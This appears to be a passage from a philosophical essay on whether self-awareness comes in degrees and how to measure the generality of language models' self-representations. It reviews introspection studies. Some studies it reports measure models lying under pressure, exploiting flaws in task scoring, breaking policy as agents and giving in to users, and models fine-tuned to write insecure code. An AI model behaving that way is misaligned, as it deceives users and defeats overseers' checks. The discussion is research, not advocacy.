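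### From less generality to less self-awareness

The conclusion doesn't follow immediately from the three premises, because self-awareness might require some minimum of generality and not come in degrees above or below it. Winning an election, for example, consists in getting enough votes, and votes come in any number. But if a candidate needs 51 per cent to win, one with 40 per cent hasn't won to a greater degree than one with 30.

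Peter Carruthers thinks that felt experience is all-or-nothing, although the mechanism he identifies it with comes in degrees. Michel (2021), in his *Review of Human and Animal Minds*, illustrates the difference by noting that a person can be kind of bald, but a figure can't be kind of a triangle. Carruthers concludes that there is no fact about whether other animals have felt experience. Michel, following Jonathan Birch, finds a double standard here, because Carruthers keeps the intuition that experience has no degrees but gives up the equally strong intuition that there must be a fact about who has it.

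Anyone who thinks self-awareness is all-or-nothing must similarly accept either that it begins at an exact share of the self row or that, for some systems, there is no fact about whether they have it. But the all-or-nothing intuition is weaker in this case, because self-awareness here is a capacity and doesn't imply any felt experience. We readily accept that someone can have a capacity, such as speaking French, to a limited extent.

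Michel also distinguishes being conscious of a dim light from being dimly conscious of a light. Similarly, Robot A might be fully aware of itself in a few respects rather than partly aware of itself. This seems right about representing itself *as itself*. If the robot's "I" is properly linked to its sensors and actions, its inability to think about its map doesn't make that link incomplete. The argument should therefore conclude that the capacity to use this representation comes in degrees, not that the robot is only half thinking of itself when it thinks "I".

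A threshold might also depend on one kind of thought instead of a number of thoughts. As de Sá Pereira describes her view, Lynne Baker held that thinking "I am tall" isn't enough for self-consciousness. A person must also be able to attribute first-person thoughts to herself, as in "I wish I were tall." If Baker is right, a creature could fill almost its entire self row without being self-conscious, and become so by filling one more cell. De Sá Pereira replies with the example of an infant who learns, through dealing with her caregivers, to represent herself as the one who is in pain, and who can freely recombine this representation of herself with being hungry or sleepy. It seems arbitrary to deny her a self-concept until she can think about her own "I"-thoughts. Baker's threshold may still mark an important change, which is a reason to report thoughts about one's own thinking separately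 instead of adding them to a total.

In *The Myth of Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness*, de Sa Pereira (2015) argues that primitive cases are ancestors of self-consciousness, not examples of it. Similarly, a caterpillar develops into a butterfly but isn't already one to a small degree. The gradualist can agree that a creature without any self-concept has no degree of conceptual self-awareness. This doesn't rule out different degrees of it among creatures that have at least some self-concept.

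The grades above the floor probably don't form a single ladder. Suppose we rank robots across domains as Camp's formula ranks thinkers across range and stimulus-independence, so that one is above another only if it is ahead somewhere and behind nowhere. Robot C, a new arrival, can think both properties to do with maps and routes of itself and others, but the only physical property it can think of itself is being low on charge. If we leave out Robot B's uncertainty, the scores for properties that each robot can think of itself are:

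| Robot | Physical state | Maps and routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Robot B ranks above Robot A. Robot C doesn't rank above, below or level with either. It has a higher total than Robot A, but the total matters only if a thought about one's map counts exactly as much as a thought about one's battery, which there is no obvious reason to assume. One could choose weights for a particular purpose. A warehouse manager worried mainly about wrong turnings would prefer Robot C, and one worried about collisions might not.

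The more domains we distinguish, the less often we can rank one system above another overall. If two systems' scores were unrelated from one domain to the next, with no ties, the chance that one of them was ahead in all *n* domains would be 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is one in 2 for two domains, one in 16 for five, and one in 512 for ten. In practice, a more capable system would often do better in every domain, so rankings would be more common than these figures suggest. Still, Hurley is right that we can be interested in how animals' capacities compare with ours without placing them all on one spectrum, and the same is true of self-awareness.

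### The version that survives

With these repairs, the argument looks like this:

1. A self-concept works in a domain to the extent that its owner can combine it with properties there that the owner can also think of others. The self-concept must have some direct links to information about its owner and to its owner's actions.
2. A self-concept can work well in one domain and badly in another, because its owner only partly grasps which thing it is, or because of a lasting limit on which thoughts it can form.
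3. Conceptual self-awareness is the capacity to use a self-concept.
4. So two systems with self-concepts can differ in conceptual self-awareness from domain to domain. One has more than the other overall only if it is ahead in some domain and behind in none.

A strict follower of Evans will still reject the idea that one can partly grasp which thing one is, but could accept a limit on use. Everyone else can accept the argument without believing that anything like Robot A exists, because the second premise is only that a self-concept *can* be limited in this way.

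Whether a trained network is limited in this way is an empirical question, but researchers can't answer it just by recording which thoughts about itself the network gets right. Like the bee with two representations of yellow, the network might get them right by using a separate self-representation for each kind of task. Researchers therefore need to test whether the network uses the same self-representation wherever it succeeds, and whether its failures begin at a boundary they could have specified before seeing the results.

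## How to measure the generality of a network's self-representations

A language model that outputs "I am often wrong about dates" may have combined a representation of itself with the property of being wrong about dates. But its training text probably contained many sentences saying that language models get dates wrong, so it may only be repeating one of them. To distinguish recombination from repetition, researchers must test a network on combinations that were absent from its training data. They have done this for years with commands, stories and invented languages, and much of what they learned also applies to self-representations.

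### Trained and untrained combinations

Language has a counterpart to the systematicity that Fodor attributed to human thought. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", an example that *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) borrows from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as theories of the mind because nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity.

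Robert Hadley proposed in 1994 that systematicity comes in levels, depending on how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe three:

- **Weak systematicity.** The learner can process new combinations of familiar words if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John".
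- **Quasi-systematicity.** The learner can also do this when one sentence contains another.
- **Strong systematicity.** The learner can process a word in a grammatical position that the word never occupied in training. An example from Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, is a learner that can process "Mathilde knows Sigurd and Sigurd knows Olav" without ever having met "Mathilde" as the subject of a sentence.

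Suppose a network were trained on sentences that refer to it only as the subject, such as "I answered the question". With weak systematicity, it could also handle "I misread the question", but it would need strong systematicity to handle "the other model misread me". Hadley's levels are a useful start, but they concern grammar, which isn't all that matters in a self row. "I am often wrong about dates" and "I am often wrong about my own reasoning" have the same grammatical form, yet a network might handle one and not the other.

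A network may also fail to recombine what it has learned because of its training examples rather than a limit in its design. Wold and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "run twice and jump" into sequences of actions. One verb never appeared in a particular half of each command during training, but always appeared in that half during the test. Three common kinds of network did better on the test when the other half of the training commands used all eight verbs more evenly. In the least varied case, the same verb always follows the same conjunction, and no learner could work out what each contributes. Similarly, a network trained on a fact about itself in only one kind of sentence has little opportunity to separate the fact from the sentence.

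Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, measures recombination by comparing a model's accuracy on trained combinations with its accuracy on untrained combinations of the same parts:

*drop* = max(0, accuracy on trained combinations − accuracy on untrained combinations)

This gives a graded notion of systematicity, because one can ask whether the drop is smaller than any chosen amount. But a model that does badly on everything has no drop at all. For yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50 per cent, Duneau therefore also calculates a score:

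*score* = (1 − 2 × drop) × accuracy on trained combinations

Three invented models show that the score doesn't entirely solve the problem.

| Accuracy on trained combinations | Accuracy on untrained combinations | Drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.55 |

The model in the bottom row does little better than guessing, but it scores higher than the model above it, which gets 70 per cent of the untrained combinations right. Reporting both accuracies is therefore better than relying on the score.

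Duneau tested models on short stories about people moving between rooms, with questions about whether someone was in a certain place. The more flexible of two kinds of neural network fitted the training stories, but its accuracy fell to chance on new combinations of the same parts. Simulated quantum circuit models did much better on these combinations. Training accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

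### A learning agent with labels for objects

In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) built a much simpler system, which makes it possible to trace how the agent succeeds on a combination it was not trained on. The agent meets 27 objects, identified only by number. It can perform six experiments on them, such as hanging an object from a spring or moving it past a compass, and it tries to predict the result. Each experiment has three possible results, so a random guess is right one time in three. The agent is given no information about the objects' mass, charge or size, but each of these properties determines the results of two experiments.

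Ried and colleagues compared a two-layer agent, which connects each object directly to predictions, with a three-layer agent, which has nine nodes in between. The three-layer agent moves from an object to a node and then from the node to a prediction. When the prediction is correct, both connections become stronger. The nodes mean nothing at first, but during training they come to work as labels for values such as "heavy" or "negatively charged".

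The researchers then withheld feedback on one pairing of an object with an experiment. Two-layer agents stayed at chance on that pairing, while three-layer agents got it right 69 ± 25 per cent of the time. A three-layer agent might learn from striking an object that it belongs with the "heavy" node. Since that node is also linked to the spring experiment, the agent can predict how far the object will stretch the spring without having tested it. The three-layer agents trained for much longer, however, at five million rounds, while the two-layer agents needed only about ten thousand to learn the pairings they were trained on.

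Ried and colleagues conclude that their agent partly satisfies Evans's generality constraint. Each label applies to several objects, which they compare to the partial recombination that Carruthers accepts as enough for concepts. That seems right, and the withheld pairing is better evidence of recombination than most animal studies can offer, because the researchers knew everything the agent had experienced. But it is only one of the possible pairings, and the wide spread in the results suggests that some agents recombined much more reliably than others.

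The agent also differs from a standard neural network, which usually spreads information over many units. Only one of the agent's nodes is active at a time, so a researcher can see which label it is using. All of its concepts are about objects, and it has no representation of itself to combine with them, so its table has no self row.

Prediction accuracy can also underestimate generality if the test doesn't give the network the information it needs to be right, because a false thought fills a cell just as a true one does. An agent that wrongly labels an object "heavy" has still combined the object with the label, and a network that wrongly represents itself as good with dates has still filled that cell of its self row.

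### A worked generality profile

In this invented example, researchers choose four domains before testing. The cases in each domain must share something besides the model's success with them. The researchers then write six self-row cells for each domain and test two language models.

| Domain | Example of a cell | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | I am likely to get this chemistry question wrong | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
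| Habits | I usually choose the cautious option | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Present situation | I have already used most of my time on this task | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Internal processing | I settled on this answer before writing the explanation | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| **Total** | | **12 of 24** | **12 of 24** |

Both models pass half of the cells, but the total is a poor guide to what either will do next. If the researchers add a seventh cell, they should expect Model P to pass if the cell is about habits and to fail if it is about the model's present situation. Model Q's profile gives no reason to expect one result over the other in either case. Someone who wanted a model to keep track of its remaining time would have a reason to avoid Model P, but the total would not show it.

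Model P's profile is also very unlikely to be an accident. Twelve passes placed at random among the 24 cells would fill two domains and leave the other two empty only about once in 450,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the researchers drew the domain boundaries in advance and that the cells are independent. If all six questions about the present situation used a format that Model P couldn't handle, the six failures would count as only one.

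Six cells per domain is also a small sample. A model that passed 60 per cent of all possible cells about habits would still pass all six about one time in twenty.

Model Q's self-concept could still have domain limits despite its even profile. Perhaps the twelve cells it passes all involve properties that people also have, such as being cautious or running out of time, and the twelve it fails involve properties peculiar to computers. The boundary would then cut across all four of the researchers' domains. The researchers could check this by sorting a new set of cells into these two groups and testing Model Q on them.

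### Controls

A pass is weak evidence of a self-representation if a model could get it without thinking about itself. Suppose Model P correctly predicts that it will fail to multiply two very long numbers in one step. Most language models would fail, so Model P could make this prediction from general knowledge about language models. The researchers should therefore add a row for another model and choose questions whose true answers differ between the two models. The row would also show whether Model P can apply each property to the other model. If it never can, its apparent success with that property doesn't count towards a self-concept, as with Robot B's uncertainty. For a fair comparison, the researchers may have to supply some information about the other model, such as a record of its past answers.

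Withholding cells is harder with a large language model than with Ried's agent, because nobody knows exactly which combinations its training text contained. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves. For the self row, researchers could partly get around this problem by inventing a property. They could call a model "dravic" if it changes its answer whenever a user objects, then fine-tune Model P on descriptions of many other models, some dravic and some not, without ever mentioning Model P. If Model P can already report that it gives way to objections, it should now be able to report that it is dravic. It can't be repeating its training text, because the word is new and the fine-tuning teaches Model P what the word means without saying whether it applies to Model P. The results of Wold and colleagues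 suggest using varied examples, so that a failure isn't simply due to monotonous training.

The next control is to find a second use for each fact. A model might answer a question about its reliability with dates but be unable to use the answer for anything else. So the researchers could give it a task involving dates and a calendar that takes time to consult, and see whether it consults the calendar when it should. They could also tell Model P something about itself that it couldn't otherwise know, such as its error rate last week, and check whether it uses this in a later task that doesn't mention it. If it does, it probably failed earlier because it lacked the information. If it can repeat the figure but never acts on it, it may be unable to use the thought.

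Finally, a model should give consistent answers when a question changes in ways that don't matter. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy questions in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged only 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. The questions weren't about the models themselves, and the researchers had selected them partly because some model had already got them wrong, so these figures don't measure how consistent a self row would be. They do show that even excellent models can pass a cell on one attempt and fail it on the next. The errors also clustered by subject, with 73 per cent in visual perception.

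The easier a question is to guess, the stricter the consistency requirement should be. With four versions of a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will get at least one right 94 per cent of the time and all four right only 6 per cent of the time, so requiring all four excludes most guessing. But a model that is right nine times out of ten would also fail about a third of the time, if its errors are independent. A profile should therefore give the average accuracy alongside the strict result, to distinguish a model that is usually right about itself from one that never is.

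### What behaviour leaves open

These controls all concern behaviour, but the generality constraint requires a thinker to use the same representation in each combination. Vegner and colleagues find a similar mismatch in research on systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most later tests measure only whether a network's outputs are systematic.

A network can behave well without the structure that its behaviour suggests. Vegner and colleagues describe a network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that became excellent at predicting the next turn, although its internal map contained roads that don't exist. When researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were possible. A network can also fail to use information it has. Another network failed on a new kind of problem even though its activations contained exactly the information it needed.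 So Model P could pass twelve cells with a separate self-representation for each domain, and where it scores zero, it could have a representation that it can't use there.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that even perfect behaviour wouldn't settle the matter. They imagine a language with just four sentences, which say that a bears some relation to a, a to b, b to a, and b to b. A network could handle this language perfectly by storing a list of them. But the list wouldn't explain why every speaker understands all four sentences and never just three. An account on which the sentences share parts explains this immediately.

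Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested a small network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni had trained it on many miniature languages, in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 new strings of words, varying which word stood for which colour. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not a word for repeating it once or nine times. A researcher could have predicted this boundary from the training data alone.

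Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current neural networks with generic designs neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Their experiments are strong evidence against Lake and Baroni's network but weak evidence about far larger language models, which they didn't test. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report contrary evidence. For example, some language models track which property belongs to which individual by giving both a matching internal tag. A combination table needs this sort of mechanism, though philosophers still disagree about whether it amounts to the symbolic structure Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

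These findings don't refute the argument about explanation, but that argument is a weaker objection to measuring partial generality than to Lake and Baroni's claim. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why no mind can think that a loves b without also being able to think that b loves a. Someone who believes in partial generality expects that such minds may exist. If the design of neural networks doesn't guarantee systematicity, that is a reason to examine each network separately.

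To do so, researchers have to look at activations as well as answers. Millière and Buckner explain that a state counts as a representation of something only if it carries information about that thing and the network uses the information. Networks can contain information they don't use, so researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. With Model P, they could look for activations that carry information about how unreliable it is with dates, and alter them to indicate that it is reliable. If Model P has a single representation of this fact, it should both describe itself as reliable and stop consulting the calendar. If only its description changes, the two behaviours probably depend on different representations, even though Model P passed both tests.

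## What language models know about their own behaviour, domain by domain

A language model can predict some of its own failures from general knowledge about language models, so researchers look for privileged access, which is self-knowledge that an outside observer could not obtain as well from the same behavioural data. In 2024 Chen and colleagues divided self-consciousness in language models into ten concepts. Later experiments have mostly tested narrower abilities, which makes their results easier to interpret.

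### Predicting a short answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would do. One question is what the second character of the model's response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If the model would respond with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions are whether it would produce an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

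The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had learnt about itself only from those examples, the second should have predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

| Target model | How often it predicted itself correctly | How often the other model predicted it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
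| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being more capable. More data didn't remove the advantage in a separate test, where GPT-4o stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2 per cent accuracy. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

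Before GPT-4o was trained to predict its own behaviour, its predictions were correct only 32.6 per cent of the time, little better than if it had always guessed the most common answer. The training did more than make it memorise facts about itself, because its predictions shifted when its behaviour later changed. Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 responses from another model, with no questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

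Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out its response internally and then reading off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. These all depend on a long text, which a model probably can't work out internally before it starts writing. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

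A model doesn't need to represent itself to do this kind of simulation. It can start answering the question about Mount Fuji and report the result, just as the walker can see the wall without representing herself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such simulation involves privileged access, but deny that this is enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires representing one's own representations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes models' advantage to access to their own learned abstractions, not to explicit awareness of how they process things. Binder's results are therefore equally consistent with a self-concept limited to short answers and with no self-concept at all.

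### Judgements about language

An identical twin might predict what you would say by considering what she would say herself. If she predicted your answers as well as you did, your success would not show that you had access to anything she lacked. Binder's second models came from different companies or generations than the first, so they were not twins in this sense.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random initialization. For pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured the difference in the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences. They also asked the models questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own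 probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's, once they had allowed for how similar the two models were. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The researchers got the same result when models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no choice was correct.

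The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they evidently understood them. But the questions were about which sentence is better English, not about the model. Someone who has learnt grammar from a book can judge a sentence wrong without considering that she often says it herself. The experiment therefore counts against privileged access in judgements about language, but it doesn't show whether these models can represent their own use of language. It also doesn't establish a boundary between language and the behaviours that Binder and colleagues tested, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not.

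### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models on four tasks without training them for any of them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, requires a model to:

- predict the word at a given position in its answer to a question;
- predict how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length;
- identify which of several wordings of a question led to a given answer of its own;
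- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself must guess.

| Task | Best of ten models | Average of the ten | Row labelled "Self Introspection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Llama 3.3 70B, 60.4% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Decision | Llama 3.3 70B, 70.3% | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Wording | Grok 4.1 Fast, 60.7% | 43.4% | 39.1% |
| Clues | GPT-4o, 99.2% | 95.3% | 94.4% |

Models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on the others. Grok 4.1 Fast was the best at identifying wordings but only eighth of ten at predicting decisions. Across the ten models, scores for predicting words and predicting decisions had a correlation of about 0.56, while scores for predicting decisions and identifying wordings were almost uncorrelated (0.01). With so few models, even the higher figure could be due to chance.

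Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. This is some evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training. Naphade and colleagues don't explain the row labelled "Self Introspection". If it gives the average for models predicting themselves, then models had an advantage only in predicting their own words and decisions, not in identifying wordings or writing clues. I wouldn't rely much on small differences here, because the paper is carelessly written in places. For example, it gives the positions of the words to be predicted as one to ten in one passage and one to three in another.

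These uneven scores do not by themselves show that models have a limited self-concept, because the tasks require different skills. Someone who knew herself perfectly could still be bad at writing clues. A model can also write good clues with little self-knowledge, since most good clues would help any guesser.

Predicting decisions looks like a better test of self-knowledge. For each of 196 dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues compared a model's prediction with the decision it reached after reasoning, and with the immediate answer it gave when not asked for a prediction. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were. But in another model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the dilemma, and the researchers conjecture that this makes it process the dilemma more carefully. If so, its predictions may not involve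 any self-representation. Introspect-Bench is therefore good evidence that a model can have some of these abilities without others, but it doesn't show whether the abilities use separate self-representations, a single one or none.

### How a model tends to behave

Someone deciding whether to trust a model usually cares more about how it tends to behave than about its next word. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could predict their own behaviour. One of their nine tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. The model then had to predict those rates, and it did well if it knew in which subjects it gave way most often.

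Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.04 between models' predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour when the models had only a description of the situation. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models also had the exact test questions. It was slightly higher, at 0.28, when they had the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' predictions about themselves had the highest correlation with a model's behaviour, at 0.35.

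| Behaviour | Model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias between demographic groups | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Misuse under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Answering questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Giving in to a user | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
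| Breaking policy as an agent, first test | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Breaking policy as an agent, second test | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Harmful acts as an agent | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Models' predictions about themselves were most accurate for answering questions correctly, at 0.43. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so there is almost nothing specific to each model to know. The tests of breaking policy are more interesting because models differ a lot in this behaviour. Here, models' predictions about themselves were more accurate than their predictions about agents in general. But other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour about as well as its own predictions did, or better, so this isn't good evidence that the model knew anything specific to itself.

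The larger models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than the smaller ones'. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Stronger models have also come out since.

These models may still have a self-concept, because a model might apply a general picture of AI assistants to itself and get itself wrong. The rates of harmful behaviour that models predicted were about 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. But training could teach a model to deny bad behaviour whenever someone asks about "you" without giving it a self-concept. The results count against detailed self-knowledge, but they don't show whether the models have a self-concept that contains little accurate information.

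Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of a single response rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation for its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. In a smaller Qwen model, accuracy rose from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent and the correlation only from 0.13 to 0.20. They suggest that while a model processes a prompt, its activations contain information about its next response, but that no single pass through the network contains information about how often the model does something across many situations.

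Researchers can specify this boundary between two kinds of question about oneself without knowing which answers a model gets right. If their explanation is correct, though, the model can combine a representation of itself with its tendencies but lacks information about what those tendencies are.

### Explaining its behaviour

A model might also know *why* it behaves as it does. Gemma-3-27B often misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would return. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that the names "max" and "min" in the code were misleading it. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only one when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

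Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of experiments to train models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. What the models learnt generalised to prompts from a different source and to questions about whether a hint had influenced an answer. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models could have learnt about themselves as an outside observer would, so their success doesn't require a self-concept.

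*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a test of how much an explanation of a model's behaviour helps other models predict what it will do. A model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering, so access to a private reasoning trace can't explain all of it.

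These results can both be right, because an explanation can be revealing without being correct. If someone defends a choice by talking about money, we learn that they care about money, even if money had nothing to do with that choice. A model's explanation might similarly reveal that model's general tendencies, which another model's explanation would not. The advantage of a model's own explanations could come from these unintended clues or from a self-concept that works for explanations.

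### Trained habits and their internal representations

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, without any description of it, and then asked the models about themselves. The models could describe a tendency to take or avoid financial risks, to write insecure code, or to steer a user into saying a particular word.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) investigated what changes inside a model when it becomes able to describe its own trained habits. They trained models to have habits involving risk, code and a word game by making a very small adjustment to a single layer. The models then described themselves correctly in all of their answers about risk and 85 per cent of their answers about code. For the word game, they were correct 66 per cent of the time when the target word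 was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring". Adding one fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the original model's activations worked about as well.

They then took two copies of a Qwen model, one trained to take risks and the other to write insecure code, and compared the vectors for the two habits:

- The vectors had little in common. Their similarity ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.
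- When the researchers removed from the risk vectors whatever they shared with the code vectors, the model still described itself as risk-taking in 92 to 100 per cent of its answers.
- When they used the vector for one habit and asked about the other, the model described itself as having the other habit in only 10 to 22 per cent of its answers.

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to a domain, and that models may be adopting different self-aware personas instead of having one unified self-awareness. Their findings are the most direct evidence so far for separate self-representations, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because taking risks and writing insecure code are different properties and belong in different columns of the combination table. Even a thinker with a single, completely general self-concept would need to represent them differently.

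The lack of transfer has the same problem. We have no reason to expect a model that takes risks to report that it writes insecure code. If we convinced someone that she is generous and she didn't start describing herself as unpunctual, we wouldn't conclude that she has two concepts of herself. The vectors also might not represent the model at all. A risk vector could simply make the model more likely to mention risk, whoever the question is about.

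A better experiment would give one model both habits, risk-taking and writing insecure code, and ask it about itself and about another model with the same habits. Researchers could compare its activations when it describes itself as risk-taking with those when it describes the other model that way. The difference might represent which model it is describing. If altering that difference also changed which model it described as writing insecure code, the two self-descriptions would share a self-representation. If only the answers about risk changed, that would be much better evidence that they don't.

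### Does training in one domain help in others?

If a model's ability to describe itself were completely separate in each domain, training that ability in one domain should not improve it in another. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, for example between flats for Macbeth and between refrigerators for Thor. They randomly set how much each character cared about each of five features, such as a flat's ceiling height. The training data included only the characters' choices, not how much they cared about each feature.

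The models then reported how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing as a given character. The table shows how closely their reports correlated with the weights they actually used.

| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice with other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
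| Preferences they already had, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences they already had, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense doesn't explain the result in the first row, because reports from models without the preference training barely correlated with these weights. The improvement in the last row is more important because it concerns 100 new characters making new kinds of choice, with preferences that the researchers had not trained. Practice at describing choices between refrigerators can therefore help a model describe choices between breakfast cereals. This fits a self-concept that works across many subjects better than a separate ability for each.

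The evidence for a self-concept is still limited. All of these decisions had the same form, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the practice helped with anything else. The models were also answering as fictional characters. A thought about how much Macbeth values high ceilings seems to belong in Macbeth's row of the table, even if the model forms it by imagining being Macbeth. Another model might also have predicted the untrained preferences just as well, since most models would probably make similar guesses about which cereal Jean Valjean would buy.

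Plunkett's results also seem to conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who found that training didn't broadly improve models' knowledge of their tendencies. This may be because Plunkett's models were shown two specific options when they reported their weights. They may have been evaluating the options as they answered, so the weights were already affecting their activations, whereas a model asked how often it gives in to users isn't giving in to them as it answers. Researchers could test this by removing the options and asking only what usually affects the model's choices. If its reports became much less accurate for both refrigerators and cereals, the important distinction would be between what a model is doing now and what it does in general, rather than between subjects.

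## What language models can report about their internal states

When Claude 3.5 Haiku did a small calculation involving the square root of 0.64, it correctly described the steps it had taken. When it added 36 and 59, it got the right answer partly through an internal mechanism for sums near 92, but its explanation left this mechanism out and listed steps it had not used. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, cite these cases as evidence that models can report some of their internal processes and not others. The wording of an explanation doesn't help much in judging whether it is accurate, because the model could have learned that wording from the many explanations of arithmetic in its training text. To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is, and one way to know is to insert the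 state into the model themselves.

### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method called concept injection. To plant the concept of bread, for example, a researcher:

1. records the model's activations at one layer just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtracts its average activations for the same request about other words;
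2. tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and will do so on some trials but not on others;
3. multiplies the recorded pattern by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer;
4. asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

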